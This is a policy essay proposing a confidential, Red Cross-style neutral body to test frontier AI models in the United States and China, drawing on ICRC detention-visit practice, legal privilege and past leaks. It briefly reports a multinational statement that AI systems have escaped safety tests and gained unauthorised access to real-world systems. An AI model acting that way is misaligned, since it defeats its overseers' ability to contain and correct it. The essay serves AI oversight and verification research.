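# Confidential neutral intermediaries for evaluating frontier AI models across rival states

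## What is proposed, and the terms needed to judge it

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation in Geneva whose delegates visit prisoners of war and other detainees. The detaining power, the authority that holds the prisoners, gives the delegates access on conditions the ICRC sets beforehand, and in exchange they report what they saw only to that power. They raise violations in private and try to persuade the people in charge to end them. The ICRC considers denouncing a violation in public only when dialogue has broken down completely and every other option has failed. This practice is called the confidential approach.

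The proposal is to let an international body into AI laboratories on similar terms. This neutral intermediary, a body that takes no side and that both Washington and Beijing accept, would send specialists to the companies that build the most capable AI systems in each country. The specialists would test unreleased models, tell the company and its government what they found, and keep the details from everyone else. The inspected country would get an outside check on its own systems without revealing their weaknesses to its rival, and the rival would know that somebody competent had examined them.

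No such body exists. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body to verify compliance with AI standards, but that neither the United States nor China signed. The two governments have begun their own dialogue, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that it will cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, published the conclusions of a 2026 forum session, which found that there was still no institution responsible for independent safety evaluation.

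The case for a Red Cross of AI testing is an argument by analogy. The laboratory corresponds to the prison, the model to the detainee, and the host state (the state whose law governs the laboratory) to the detaining power. The analogy is imperfect. The ICRC visits detainees for their own sake, whereas an AI inspection would protect people outside the laboratory, many of them in the rival country. It is also less clear whom in government the inspectors should talk to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American departments and offices with something to contribute on frontier AI, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and concludes that none of them is clearly responsible for model evaluation. China has a similar problem with its own ministries.

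### Models, weights and what stays inside the laboratory

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The standard rises whenever somebody trains a better model, so testers have had to use rules of thumb to decide which models qualify. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the first year of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, describes choosing systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. The institute used the amount of computation spent on training as a rough guide, because more computation tends to produce a more capable model, but it acknowledged that this method could miss other risky systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) relied more heavily on training computation. It used "frontier" only for training runs larger than any yet carried out,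 and set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and can run it elsewhere, strip out its safeguards or train it further for another purpose. Laboratories therefore guard their weights closely, and a host state will be wary of any foreigner who works near them. The United States and China are already highly suspicious of each other. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the two governments discussing AI incidents amid accusations of AI theft.

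An internal model is one that is available to a laboratory's staff but not to the public. It may be a product a few weeks from launch, or a system that the laboratory uses for its own research and has no plans to sell.

The difference matters a good deal to a rival government, which can test a released model much as any customer would, by opening an account and putting questions to it. Specialists call this black-box access, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that many audits require nothing more. Even this access lasts only as long as the host state allows it. In June 2026 two of the most capable American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went offline worldwide for 18 days because of a US government export-control decision (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed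 to parliament that every user had lost access, including Dutch users.

Outsiders cannot query a model that a company uses only internally. The host government may not have much more access. In August 2026 ARI, an American policy group, called for federal visibility into the frontier models that companies deploy internally, which implies that Washington does not yet have it dependably. Companies are cautious even with each other. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

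A government has reason to care about untested models in a rival's laboratories because they could cause accidents or be used against it deliberately. The 21-country statement said that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A model that escapes a test environment in California can reach a computer in Shanghai as easily as one in Ohio. A government that cannot measure its rival's best model also has to guess how much that model would help in a cyberattack, and a cautious defence ministry will guess high. A proposal published in Lawfare, the American national security law publication, calls for states to exchange the results of model evaluations, much as they once exchanged military data, on the ground that transparency has long steadied relations between states. *Mechanisms to Verify International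 Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that a country may want to confirm that AI capabilities are advancing slowly, or that a particular model has some claimed quality.

### Evaluation, verification and monitoring

People use these three words loosely, and a good deal of confusion about an "inspectorate for AI" comes from running them together.

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Apollo Research (2025), a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour, defines it as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems", and says it includes benchmarking and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. In red-teaming, experts try to get the model to produce something harmful.

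For example, the AI Security Institute has made extensive use of an exercise in which testers hide a short string of text, the "flag", inside a target computer system. They give the model software tools, instructions and some code to help it recover from errors, then let it try to break in. If the model returns the flag, it has shown that it can carry out that attack, and no human has to grade the result. A failure is less conclusive, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or differently worded instructions. The institute wrote, before February 2025, that the science was too young for evaluations to certify any system as safe, and that they provided a snapshot.

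Verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreed rule, so that another party can rely on the answer. The rule must be precise enough to check. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how governments can turn broad goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims before they discuss ways of checking them. A limit on the size of training runs is an example. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose such a limit as part of an agreement led by the United States and China, enforced by tracking AI chips. Scher and Thiergart had earlier described how inspectors might check compliance. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that none could be removed unnoticed. Each data centre would keep a register of what its chips had been doing, and the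 inspectors would confirm the entries by, for instance, running some of the declared work again. If the unexplained hours were too few for a forbidden training run, the data centre would have shown that it kept the rule, without anyone needing to ask the model a question.

Monitoring means watching something continuously, or at short intervals, to notice changes. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) gives an example from the cold war. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

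The inspectors at Votkinsk used monitoring to verify that the Soviet Union was keeping the treaty. They did no evaluation, because nobody needed to find out what a missile could do. An AI model's capabilities, however, are often uncertain. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the inspector's question shifts from "is this substance present?" to "is this capability dangerous?", and that some older inspection procedures never required such judgments.

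Evaluation and verification overlap when two states agree on a rule about capability, for example that neither will deploy a model able to carry out a certain class of cyberattack unaided. Testing a model helps show whether a state is complying, but the verifier must also establish that the tested model is the one the laboratory actually uses. Scher and Thiergart list this among the main difficulties, along with keeping the process secure for both parties and making the tests effective. A body modelled on the ICRC would mainly evaluate. Whether its work could also count as verification depends on how much the other state learns.

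### Has anyone proposed this before?

AI is usually compared with other fields that have international institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* names two models in its title, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, by Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), models its panel on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer to combine the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons with the sensor network that detects nuclear tests.

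Some designs do without a neutral body. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would place American and Chinese inspectors inside the frontier companies, where they would have wide physical access and could read internal messages, work logs and code. *International Agreements on AI Safety* expects national testing institutes to carry out evaluations under an international agreement, and says they would probably need to recognise one another's results. Arms control treaties between two states have usually relied on direct inspection. In a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other 95% of the time. Institutional inspectors appeared at a rate of 4.9% in bilateral treaties and 47.4% in multilateral ones.

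The Red Cross has already served as a model for proposals about cyberspace. In Time (2015), Tim Maurer and Duncan Hollis argued for a global federation modelled on the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement. According to Alex Grigsby of the Council on Foreign Relations, the federation would link the emergency teams that respond to computer break-ins and offer neutral help to whoever needed it. Korzak and Lin's *Proposal for a Cyber-International Committee of the Red Cross* (2018) describes an organisation that would grow out of technology companies and bring relief to the victims of serious cyberattacks. It would not assign blame or gather intelligence for governments, as MeriTalk's *Is It Time for a Cyber Red Cross* reported. Both proposals adopt the Red Cross's relief work but not the ICRC's confidential prison visits. Searches up to December 2026 found no author who applies the model of those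 visits to the testing of AI models. One may well exist, but Korzak and Lin's proposal is the nearest precedent found.

### The argument in seven premises

Laid out in full, the argument that an ICRC-style promise could open the laboratories of rival states needs the following to be true.

1. **The body can keep its promise of confidentiality.** No court can compel its staff to hand over their findings, no employee leaks them, and no intelligence service steals them.
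2. **The promise wins consent that governments and laboratories would otherwise refuse.** Confidentiality has to make the difference. If a laboratory would have let the testers in anyway, or would keep them out whatever they promised, the promise has bought nothing.
3. **Findings given in private change conduct.** A laboratory that learns of a dangerous fault from the inspectors repairs it, delays the release or tightens its security, without any public pressure to do so.
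4. **The arrangement reassures the rival.** The other government draws some comfort from the inspection even though it does not read the report.
5. **Both sides accept the inspector as neutral.** Washington and Beijing each believe that the body, its staff and its funders are not working for the other.
6. **The inspector sees enough to find what matters.** The access on offer, to the right models and in sufficient depth, is enough for a competent team to discover a serious danger if there is one.
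7. **The secrets stay safe.** The weights, the training methods and any military uses of the model are no more exposed after the visit than before it.

These play different roles in the argument. Evaluators need both neutrality and a credible promise to be admitted at all. Changing the laboratory's conduct and reassuring the rival are separate benefits, and a body could deliver one without the other. For example, an American laboratory might quietly fix a fault while Beijing learned nothing and stayed as worried as before. Evaluators' access also conflicts with secrecy, because the laboratory has to trust them with everything they may examine.

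## What the Red Cross promises when it visits detainees

The ICRC promises confidentiality within limits, and it has published the circumstances in which it may share its concerns with others. It also asks a lot of the detaining authorities in return.

### What happens on a visit

Before the ICRC visits detainees, the detaining authorities must accept its standard procedures, including five conditions it refuses to negotiate. Delegates must be able to reach every place of detention and every detainee covered by the Geneva Conventions or the access agreement. In each place, they must be free to enter all the premises that serve the detainees. They must be able to interview detainees of their choice in private and return as often as they need to. The authorities must also supply a complete list of detainees or let the ICRC register people and draw up a list itself.

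Each of these rules prevents one way of deceiving the delegates. A warden who could choose which prisoners were interviewed would pick contented or frightened ones. If he knew the delegates would never return, he could clean the cells for a day. If nobody had a list of names, he could move an inconvenient prisoner to another building until the delegates left.

The 1949 Geneva Conventions require private interviews as part of a visiting procedure from which states may not depart. Under the 1929 Convention on prisoners of war, interviews without witnesses were only the general rule. *Protection of detainees* (Aeschlimann 2005), whose author headed the ICRC's protection division, gives a visit to Theresienstadt in June 1944 as a particular reason for making the procedure binding. The Nazis had made the camp look like a model settlement. SS officers escorted the ICRC representative constantly,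 and he could not speak alone with the Jewish internees. According to Aeschlimann, he did not realise what the camp was or what awaited the people in it.

The visiting team is made up of one or more delegates who specialise in detention, usually with colleagues such as a doctor, an engineer, a nutritionist or an interpreter. They first meet the people in charge, explain what they intend to do and collect basic facts such as the number of detainees and the plans of the building. Staff then show them round, including the punishment cells, interrogation rooms, kitchens and exercise yards. Next, the delegates interview detainees in private, with no time limit. They may tell the authorities what a detainee said only if the detainee has given informed consent, and they check each account against other sources and what they have seen themselves. At a closing meeting, they give the authorities their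 observations, propose remedies, note the officials' answers and discuss how to follow up.

Registration makes it harder for a government to make a prisoner disappear. In a war between states, the ICRC also normally tells the prisoner's country and family that he or she is in custody, unless the news could harm the prisoner or the relatives. The detaining state's enemy therefore learns who is in captivity, but not what the delegates thought of the prison. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a rival would know that inspectors had examined a particular model without learning the result.

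After a visit, according to Aeschlimann, the ICRC writes working documents with findings and recommendations, then summary reports on one or more prisons or on a single problem. It takes these up at every level of the chain of command. Under its 2005 policy on responding to breaches of the law, *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross in the event of violations*, every report carries a notice that the contents are strictly confidential. The authorities who receive it may not show any part of it to a third party or to the public.

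Under the ICRC's definition of "the authorities", a ministry may circulate a report internally and send it to other parts of the executive that have to act on the recommendations, but may not give it to parliament or the courts. The restriction applies to the content in any document, so an official who copies a finding into an email has to protect the email as well.

The ICRC warns that even a report with favourable comments does not prove that a prison has no problems, and that a visit is never an endorsement. Delegates may leave a problem out of a report because they did not see it, because a detainee withheld consent, or because they expect to achieve more by concentrating on something else. This makes it less likely that a rival government could take much comfort from the mere fact that an AI inspection took place.

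The ICRC treats what it passes on as allegations, which the authorities must investigate for themselves, and does not design its reports as evidence for a prosecution. It wants to stop current abuse and prevent more, and describes its focus as "rectification rather than retribution". According to Aeschlimann, in 2004 the ICRC visited 571,503 detainees in 2,435 places of detention, in more than 80 countries.

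### Where the right to visit comes from

In a war between states, a government that holds prisoners of war has a legal duty to admit the ICRC. Article 126 of the *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* (the Third Geneva Convention of 1949) allows delegates to visit any place where prisoners of war may be, choose which places to visit, and interview prisoners without witnesses. The detaining power may not restrict the length or frequency of visits. It may forbid a visit only for "imperative military necessity", and only as an exceptional and temporary measure.

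The ICRC must submit its delegates to the detaining power for approval, so a government can turn down a person it distrusts. Article 126 also allows the two enemy states to agree that compatriots of the prisoners may join a visit.

Article 143 of the Fourth Convention, which protects civilians, gives Red Cross representatives the same freedom to choose which places to visit, with the same narrow exception for military necessity, according to a summary by the Israeli human rights organisation HaMoked. According to the *Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention* (2021), states now recognise the ICRC's access to everyone detained in relation to an international armed conflict as customary law, meaning that it rests on general practice as well as on treaties.

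The same commentary describes Article 126 as a way to scrutinise compliance on the spot. Such scrutiny falls short of verification because the prisoners' own government does not receive the report and so cannot rely on it.

Outside wars between states, the ICRC needs permission to visit detainees. In a civil war, it may offer its services under Article 3, which is common to all four Conventions, but the parties have no duty to let it see their prisoners. In riots, political crackdowns and other violence short of war, it relies on a right of initiative in the statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, and the government may decline. Aeschlimann estimated in 2005 that about 75% of the contexts in which the ICRC was visiting detainees were not armed conflicts, so most of its visiting operations, counted by context, depended on permission.

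Aeschlimann writes that this permission can be a spoken authorisation, an exchange of letters, a safe-conduct signed by a minister, an executive order or a formal accord. Some accords have treaty status, such as those with South Africa in 1995 and Azerbaijan in 2000. An international body for testing AI would start from the same position as the ICRC in a country at peace. No treaty obliges the United States or China to open a laboratory to it, so it would have to negotiate access, and either government could refuse.

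Article 126 obliges states to admit the delegates but does not require the delegates to keep their findings private. Confidentiality is a method the ICRC has chosen. In a memorandum on its immunity from testimony in court, the ICRC calls it an essential tool for building the trust that gets delegates in, opens lines of communication, influences conduct and keeps staff safe. On its legal blog, the ICRC describes confidentiality as a "functional necessity" and not an aim in itself. Because the ICRC chose this method, it can also decide when the method has stopped working.

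### From private talks to public condemnation

The ICRC adopted guidelines on that decision in 1981 and replaced them with a fuller policy in 2005. It published both so that governments could predict, as far as possible, what it would do. The 2005 policy, which the ICRC still lists among its policy documents, sets out four steps, from the most private to the most public.

The ICRC always begins by privately approaching the officials directly responsible for a violation, or people at other levels of the same authority, and trying to persuade them to change their conduct. It argues from experience that officials talk more candidly in private, and that private talks are less likely to turn a humanitarian problem into a political one. It takes the other three steps only when persuasion has not worked, and then tries to return to private dialogue as soon as possible.

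If private talks fail, the ICRC may discreetly ask a third party for help, a step it calls humanitarian mobilisation. It looks for someone who is close to the authorities or whom they listen to. This is usually another government, because Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges every state to "respect and to ensure respect" for them, but it may also be a regional organisation or an individual. The ICRC must have every reason to believe that the third party will keep the approach confidential, and it may share confidential information with them only to the extent strictly necessary. It gives no opinion on what measures another state should take.

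The ICRC can tell selected outsiders about its concerns long before it says anything in public, and its policy does not require the detaining power's agreement. A government considering whether to admit AI inspectors on the same terms would notice that they could discuss an American model with an American ally, or a Chinese model with a government friendly to Beijing.

The ICRC may next announce publicly that it is worried about the quality of its dialogue with a party, or about how that party has responded to its recommendations on a particular problem. It may mention the problem in general terms, but it does not say whether the conduct is illegal, describe the details or disclose what it recommended. The announcement puts pressure on the authorities to take the talks seriously. It also stops outsiders from mistaking the ICRC's silence for a sign that conditions are satisfactory.

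Public condemnation is the last step. The ICRC states publicly that acts attributable to a party to the conflict violate international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. It may do so whether or not the public already knows about the acts. Four conditions must all hold:

1. The violations are major, and they have happened repeatedly or are likely to happen again.
2. Delegates saw the violations themselves, or reliable sources that can be checked establish that they took place and on what scale.
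3. Private representations have not ended the violations, and neither has humanitarian mobilisation, if the ICRC tried it.
4. Publicity would serve the interests of the people whom the violations affect or threaten.

The ICRC may condemn violations publicly when all four conditions are met, but it doesn't have to. The policy treats condemnation as an exceptional step, for use when the ICRC has exhausted every other reasonable means of influence, when the violations are clearly part of a deliberate policy, or when it cannot reach the authorities at all and is convinced that only public pressure will help. It must consider the victims' long-term interests as well as their immediate ones. It accepts a heavier responsibility when its delegates have witnessed particularly serious events that the public knows nothing about.

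These conditions suit continuing abuse by an identifiable authority under settled law, and they would fit AI less well. Guards who beat prisoners this month will probably beat them next month, so delegates have time to see whether persuasion works, whereas a single release of a dangerous model could be enough to cause serious harm. Governments also haven't agreed on a code comparable to the Geneva Conventions defining which properties of a model count as a violation. An AI body could keep the four steps, but it would need its own definition of a serious finding and probably a much faster timetable.

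The ICRC also avoids becoming a judge between enemies by declining several tasks that an inspectorate might take on. It will not act as a commission of inquiry, and as a rule it takes no part in one. If all the parties to a conflict ask, it may help them set up a commission by suggesting qualified people from outside the ICRC. It carries complaints from one warring party to another only if they have no other means of communication. If a government asks it to record the consequences of a violation, it sends delegates only where their presence would help its humanitarian work, and only after assurances that nobody will use the visit for political ends.

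### The limits of the promise

In 2012 the ICRC adopted a separate policy on its confidential approach, which it said was under debate in a world that demanded openness. The policy was meant to clarify what the approach involves and what its limits are. The 2005 policy had already stated that the ICRC's confidentiality is not unconditional.

The ICRC's promise of confidentiality depends on how the authorities behave. Under its 2005 policy, the ICRC keeps its findings private in exchange for the authorities' commitment to take account of its recommendations. The justification for this silence depends on the quality of the dialogue and what it achieves for the detainees. If nothing is improving, silence starts to help the government, which can cite the ICRC's visits as proof of good faith while the abuse continues and the delegates' silence helps conceal it.

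A government can cause similar harm by publishing selectively, for example by releasing one favourable report and withholding several damning ones. In such a case, the ICRC reserves the right to publish all the information it has. This gives governments a reason to keep even favourable reports confidential.

In the notes to its confidentiality policy, the ICRC (2012) refers to the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between an "ethic of responsibility", under which an organisation answers for the foreseeable results of its actions, and an "ethic of ultimate ends", under which it upholds a moral principle even when the results are bad. The case for confidentiality rests mostly on the first, since the ICRC expects detainees to fare better if it keeps quiet. But the 2012 policy also allows the ICRC, in exceptional cases, to denounce major violations with no hope of a tangible outcome, which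 is harder to justify by results alone. Lesser violations stay in private dialogue unless they become serious enough to fall under the 2005 policy.

Confidentiality also has a time limit. When the ICRC issued the 2012 policy, it opened its general files after 40 years and files with personal information after 60. Its *Rules governing Access to the Archives* (2017) lengthened both periods by ten years, so researchers can now read the general archives 50 years after a file's end date. They must wait 70 years for records such as personnel files, the minutes of closed-door meetings, and general files that the ICRC withheld at 50 years because they could endanger people or damage its work. The Assembly, the ICRC's governing body, may extend the periods for some categories. People whom the ICRC visited or followed individually can ask for the information about themselves earlier.

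The ICRC releases the files in large batches. The public archives run up to 1975, and the ICRC plans to open the next series, covering 1976 to 1985, in 2035. *A balancing act* (2019), a history of the archive rules, presents them as a compromise between independent scrutiny and the organisation's continuing work. It notes that the ICRC has been in Afghanistan since 1978 and in Colombia since 1980, so a decades-old file may still concern people the ICRC has to deal with. AI developers replace their models within a much shorter time. A report closed for 50 years would help historians, but it would come far too late to hold anybody at the laboratory to account.

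### Secrecy, contracts and anonymous sources

The ICRC keeps its findings confidential but is open about its methods and activities. It publishes its visiting conditions, its rules for speaking out and figures on how many people it has visited. It withholds what delegates saw and heard in a particular prison, because disclosure could end their access or endanger a detainee.

AI companies and their outside testers are more familiar with commercial non-disclosure agreements. In a typical one, the tester agrees not to reveal what the company shows it, and the company can release the tester from that duty or sue if the tester talks. The ICRC's framework agreements instead have a standard clause that binds the authority, which agrees not to pass the ICRC's communications beyond the intended recipient and not to allow their use in legal proceedings without the ICRC's written consent. The ICRC decides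 when it will speak. An AI inspectorate that signed an ordinary non-disclosure agreement with a laboratory would probably give up both public steps in the 2005 policy.

ICRC delegates have no right to publish findings on their own, even if they think the organisation has stayed silent too long. All staff sign a pledge of discretion and accept "an obligation analogous to that of professional secrecy", because whatever they learn on duty belongs to the ICRC.

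ICRC delegates keep a detainee's account from the public and take it to the authorities only if the detainee agrees, whereas a journalist protecting an anonymous source publishes the story and conceals the name. A detainee who fears reprisals can forbid the delegates to use his account even in a confidential meeting. The ICRC therefore owes confidentiality to the detainee as well as to the detaining power. If the detaining power loses its claim to confidentiality by ignoring the ICRC's recommendations, the ICRC still owes it to the detainee.

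### What each side gives

The detaining power lets outsiders walk through its cells and talk alone with detainees who may hate it, and it gives up control over what the visitors see. The Geneva Conventions require it to give this access in a war between states. In other situations, access depends on its permission, which it can withdraw.

In return, the government receives the findings in private. Officials hear about a problem before anyone else does and can correct it without public embarrassment. They often get practical help too. The ICRC trains prison staff, repairs water systems, and in some places supplies soap, food or medicine that the authorities have failed to provide. A government that wants to run its prisons better has reason to value the visits even if it cares little about its reputation.

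The ICRC can also threaten to condemn a government publicly. It seldom needs to mention this threat, because the conditions for public condemnation are published and any official can read them. The threat grows with access, since delegates who have inspected every cell could reveal far more than an organisation that had never been inside. But a government that the ICRC has condemned may refuse to let the delegates back in, and prisoners lose the most from that, so the ICRC has to consider their long-term interests before it speaks.

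## Keeping the promise: legal immunity, leaks and break-ins

The ICRC can decide when to speak only if nobody else can obtain what its delegates know. A court could order a delegate to testify, an official could pass a report to a newspaper, or an intelligence service could copy the files. The ICRC has strong legal protection against courts, but it has suffered both leaks and a large data theft.

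### The interpreter who wanted to testify

In 1999 prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court in The Hague, wanted to call a former ICRC interpreter as a witness. He had accompanied delegates to places of detention in the Bosnian town of Bosanski Šamac and to an exchange of civilians. He had approached the prosecutors himself, and they considered his evidence important for proving the guilt of some of the accused, who faced charges including murder and torture. The ICRC objected, and on 27 July the ICTY (1999) ruled in the Simić decision that he should not give the evidence.

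The prosecutors sympathised with the ICRC's concerns but wanted the judges to weigh them against the needs of each trial. They proposed seven measures to hide that an ICRC employee had testified. The ICRC replied that even a suggestion that it had supplied evidence would do grave damage. It added that the interpreter's willingness to testify made no difference, because what he had learned on duty belonged to the organisation.

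Two of the three judges agreed with the ICRC. They reasoned that the Geneva Conventions, which give the ICRC tasks such as visiting prisoners, must also give it the means to carry out those tasks. Confidentiality is one of those means, because warring parties admit only people they trust. The states that ratified the Conventions had therefore accepted a duty to keep ICRC information out of legal proceedings. Because 188 states had ratified them, and states had generally respected the ICRC's practice, the judges found the same rule in customary law, which bound the tribunal too. They refused to weigh the ICRC's interest against the value of the testimony, because the rule barred the evidence however important it was.

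The argument depends on a prediction that governments would deny the ICRC access if its staff testified. The ICRC conceded that nobody could fully verify this, because it had consistently refused to testify about conflicts since the Second World War. (In 1946 it had let three delegates answer written questions from the defence at Nuremberg.) The judges relied on sworn statements from a senior ICRC official and from General Sir Rupert Smith. Smith described the ICRC's 1995 agreement with the Bosnian Serbs to evacuate civilians from the enclave of Žepa, and he thought those civilians would probably have died otherwise. This is good evidence that trust matters, but it does not show how much trust the ICRC would lose if one staff member testified.

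A new body for testing AI could not rely on the same reasoning, because it would have no treaty mandate from which a court could infer a privilege and no decades of practice that states had accepted. Governments would have to write the protection down in advance.

### What the ICRC's privilege covers

The International Criminal Court (ICC) adopted the privilege in Rule 73 of its Rules of Procedure and Evidence. The rule protects whatever the ICRC learns in performing its functions, and it covers current and former staff. The court may use the material only if the ICRC waives the privilege, raises no written objection after consultations, or has already made the information public. If the judges think ICRC evidence is of great importance to a case, they must consult the ICRC, but the ICRC decides whether to release it. Prosecutors may still use the same facts if they obtain them from someone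 who learned them independently.

More than 100 states helped negotiate these rules. According to an ICRC memorandum, they granted this privilege to no other organisation, governmental or otherwise. The UN tribunal for Rwanda took the same view in 2005, repeating a remark from the Simić case that the finding "does not open the floodgates in respect of other organizations".

Rule 73 applies only at the ICC, which neither the United States nor China has joined. In national courts the ICRC relies mainly on status agreements, which are treaties that set out its legal position in a state's territory, or on national laws with the same effect. It had such protection in 103 countries in April 2015 and was negotiating with thirteen more. Ten years later the number was more than 110, according to *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025). Romania, for example, signed an agreement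 in March 2024 and has since ratified it, the ICRC reports. Where no agreement exists, the ICRC can still claim a right under customary law not to testify, as Rona advised its delegates in *The ICRC's privilege not to testify* (2002). A national judge may be harder to persuade of this right than an international tribunal was.

A typical agreement gives the ICRC and its staff immunity from legal process and makes its archives inviolable. Croatia's agreement provided that delegation members "shall not be called as witnesses", and Russia, Switzerland and the Philippines accepted similar terms.

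The ICRC interprets the privilege very broadly. In its view, the privilege applies in civil and criminal trials, public inquiries, inquests, arbitration, truth commissions and freedom of information requests. It can extend to consultants and to volunteers whom the ICRC sends with its teams. A leaked document also stays protected, so a court may not admit a confidential report merely because a newspaper has printed it.

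### Reports in other people's hands

Legal privilege cannot stop a newspaper from printing a leaked report. In late 2006 the ICRC gained access to fourteen detainees whom the CIA had held in secret prisons abroad and then moved to Guantánamo Bay. They described beatings, sleep deprivation, extreme temperatures and, in some cases, waterboarding, which simulates drowning. In 2007 the ICRC sent the US authorities a confidential report on its findings. At least five copies went to the CIA and senior White House officials, according to The Spokesman-Review, an American newspaper.

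Mark Danner, a journalism professor, obtained a copy of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report on CIA prisons and published long extracts in the New York Review of Books in 2009. He did not say how he got it. The Los Angeles Times' *Red Cross calls CIA prisons ‘inhuman’* reported that the full text became public that April. The ICRC condemned the leak, confirmed that the report was genuine and refused to discuss its contents. Its spokesman warned that leaks could make its work harder, according to Swissinfo's *ICRC condemns leak of US torture report*. In May 2004, the Wall Street Journal had printed extracts from an earlier ICRC report, on detention in Iraq, according to the ICRC's *Iraq* (2004).

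At least two parties hold a confidential report, and any of them can leak it. The ICRC can choose its staff carefully and bind them to secrecy for life, but it can't do this with officials in the ministry that receives the report. Its recent status agreements therefore also bind the recipient, with much the same secrecy clause as its framework agreements.

When a government's own law requires it to disclose a document, the ICRC expects officials to oppose disclosure by every available means and, if those fail, to get the ICRC's information exempted. The clause gives the ICRC a firm basis for demanding this and for complaining after a leak, but a complaint cannot make a published report secret again.

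An AI inspectorate would face a harder version of this problem, because it would probably report to a private company as well as to a government. A treaty with the host state would not automatically bind the company or its engineers, some of whom will later work for competitors. A leak could also do more harm. The 2007 report embarrassed the US government, but until the laboratory fixed the fault, a report explaining how to defeat a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. Inspectors could reduce the risk by leaving details of the method out of the written report and showing them only to the engineers fixing the fault.

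### Break-ins

In January 2022 the ICRC discovered that intruders had broken into servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people. The data came from at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies and concerned missing people, separated families and detainees, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022).

The ICRC (2022) later published a frank account of what had gone wrong. The intruders got in on 9 November 2021 through a known software flaw that the ICRC had not patched in time. They then disguised themselves as legitimate users, which let them read the data even though it was encrypted. They had written some of their code specifically for the ICRC's servers, and most of it got past the protective software. A security company working for the ICRC noticed something odd within 70 days, compared with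 an average of 212 days in an IBM study that the ICRC cited.

The ICRC does not know who the intruders were. They asked for no ransom, and as of June 2022 the ICRC knew of no attempt to publish or sell the data, although it had to presume the data had been copied. The servers supported a service that reunites families. The intrusion did not spread to other systems because the ICRC keeps them separate, so nothing in its account suggests that the intruders reached its reports on prisons. They were still inside the servers for more than two months, even though the ICRC had already begun a programme to improve its security.

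In the other case, the target was the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which checks that states have given up chemical weapons. Russia is a member. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, travelled to The Hague on diplomatic passports in April 2018. They parked a rented car beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* reports that Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation on 13 April, with help from the Dutch civilian intelligence service and Britain.

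The US indictment alleges that the four men planned to go on to a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland. The laboratory worked for the OPCW and was analysing the chemical agent Britain had connected to the poisoning of a former GRU officer. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, a member state tried to break into the inspectorate, and planned to break into its laboratory, while the laboratory was working on a case of direct interest to that state.

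The same indictment describes how GRU officers stole athletes' medical records from anti-doping organisations in 2016, altered some of the documents, and published information about roughly 250 people. Forgery would be especially awkward for an inspectorate that had promised silence. If someone published a doctored report that a Chinese model had failed a safety test, the inspectors could hardly deny it without revealing something about the real result.

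An AI inspectorate would be a tempting target because its files could contain unrepaired weaknesses in both countries' best models. It could keep fewer records by leaving detailed results at the laboratory and deleting working notes after each inspection, but it would still need some to compare one visit with the next. The OPCW (2018) said that the Netherlands, as its host country, was in charge of protecting its headquarters. An AI inspectorate in Europe would likewise depend on its host's security services, and China would have reason to ask how close those services were to the United States.

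### The legal position of AI evaluators

AI evaluators today usually work under a contract with the laboratory or belong to a government. They have no counterpart to Rule 73 or to the ICRC's status agreements.

A contract limits what an evaluator may volunteer, but it does not override a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Many non-disclosure agreements expressly allow any disclosure that the law requires. If an American model caused a serious accident, the victims' lawyers and a congressional committee would both want the evaluator's notes. A judge could restrict who read them, but in the Simić case the ICRC rejected that kind of protection as inadequate.

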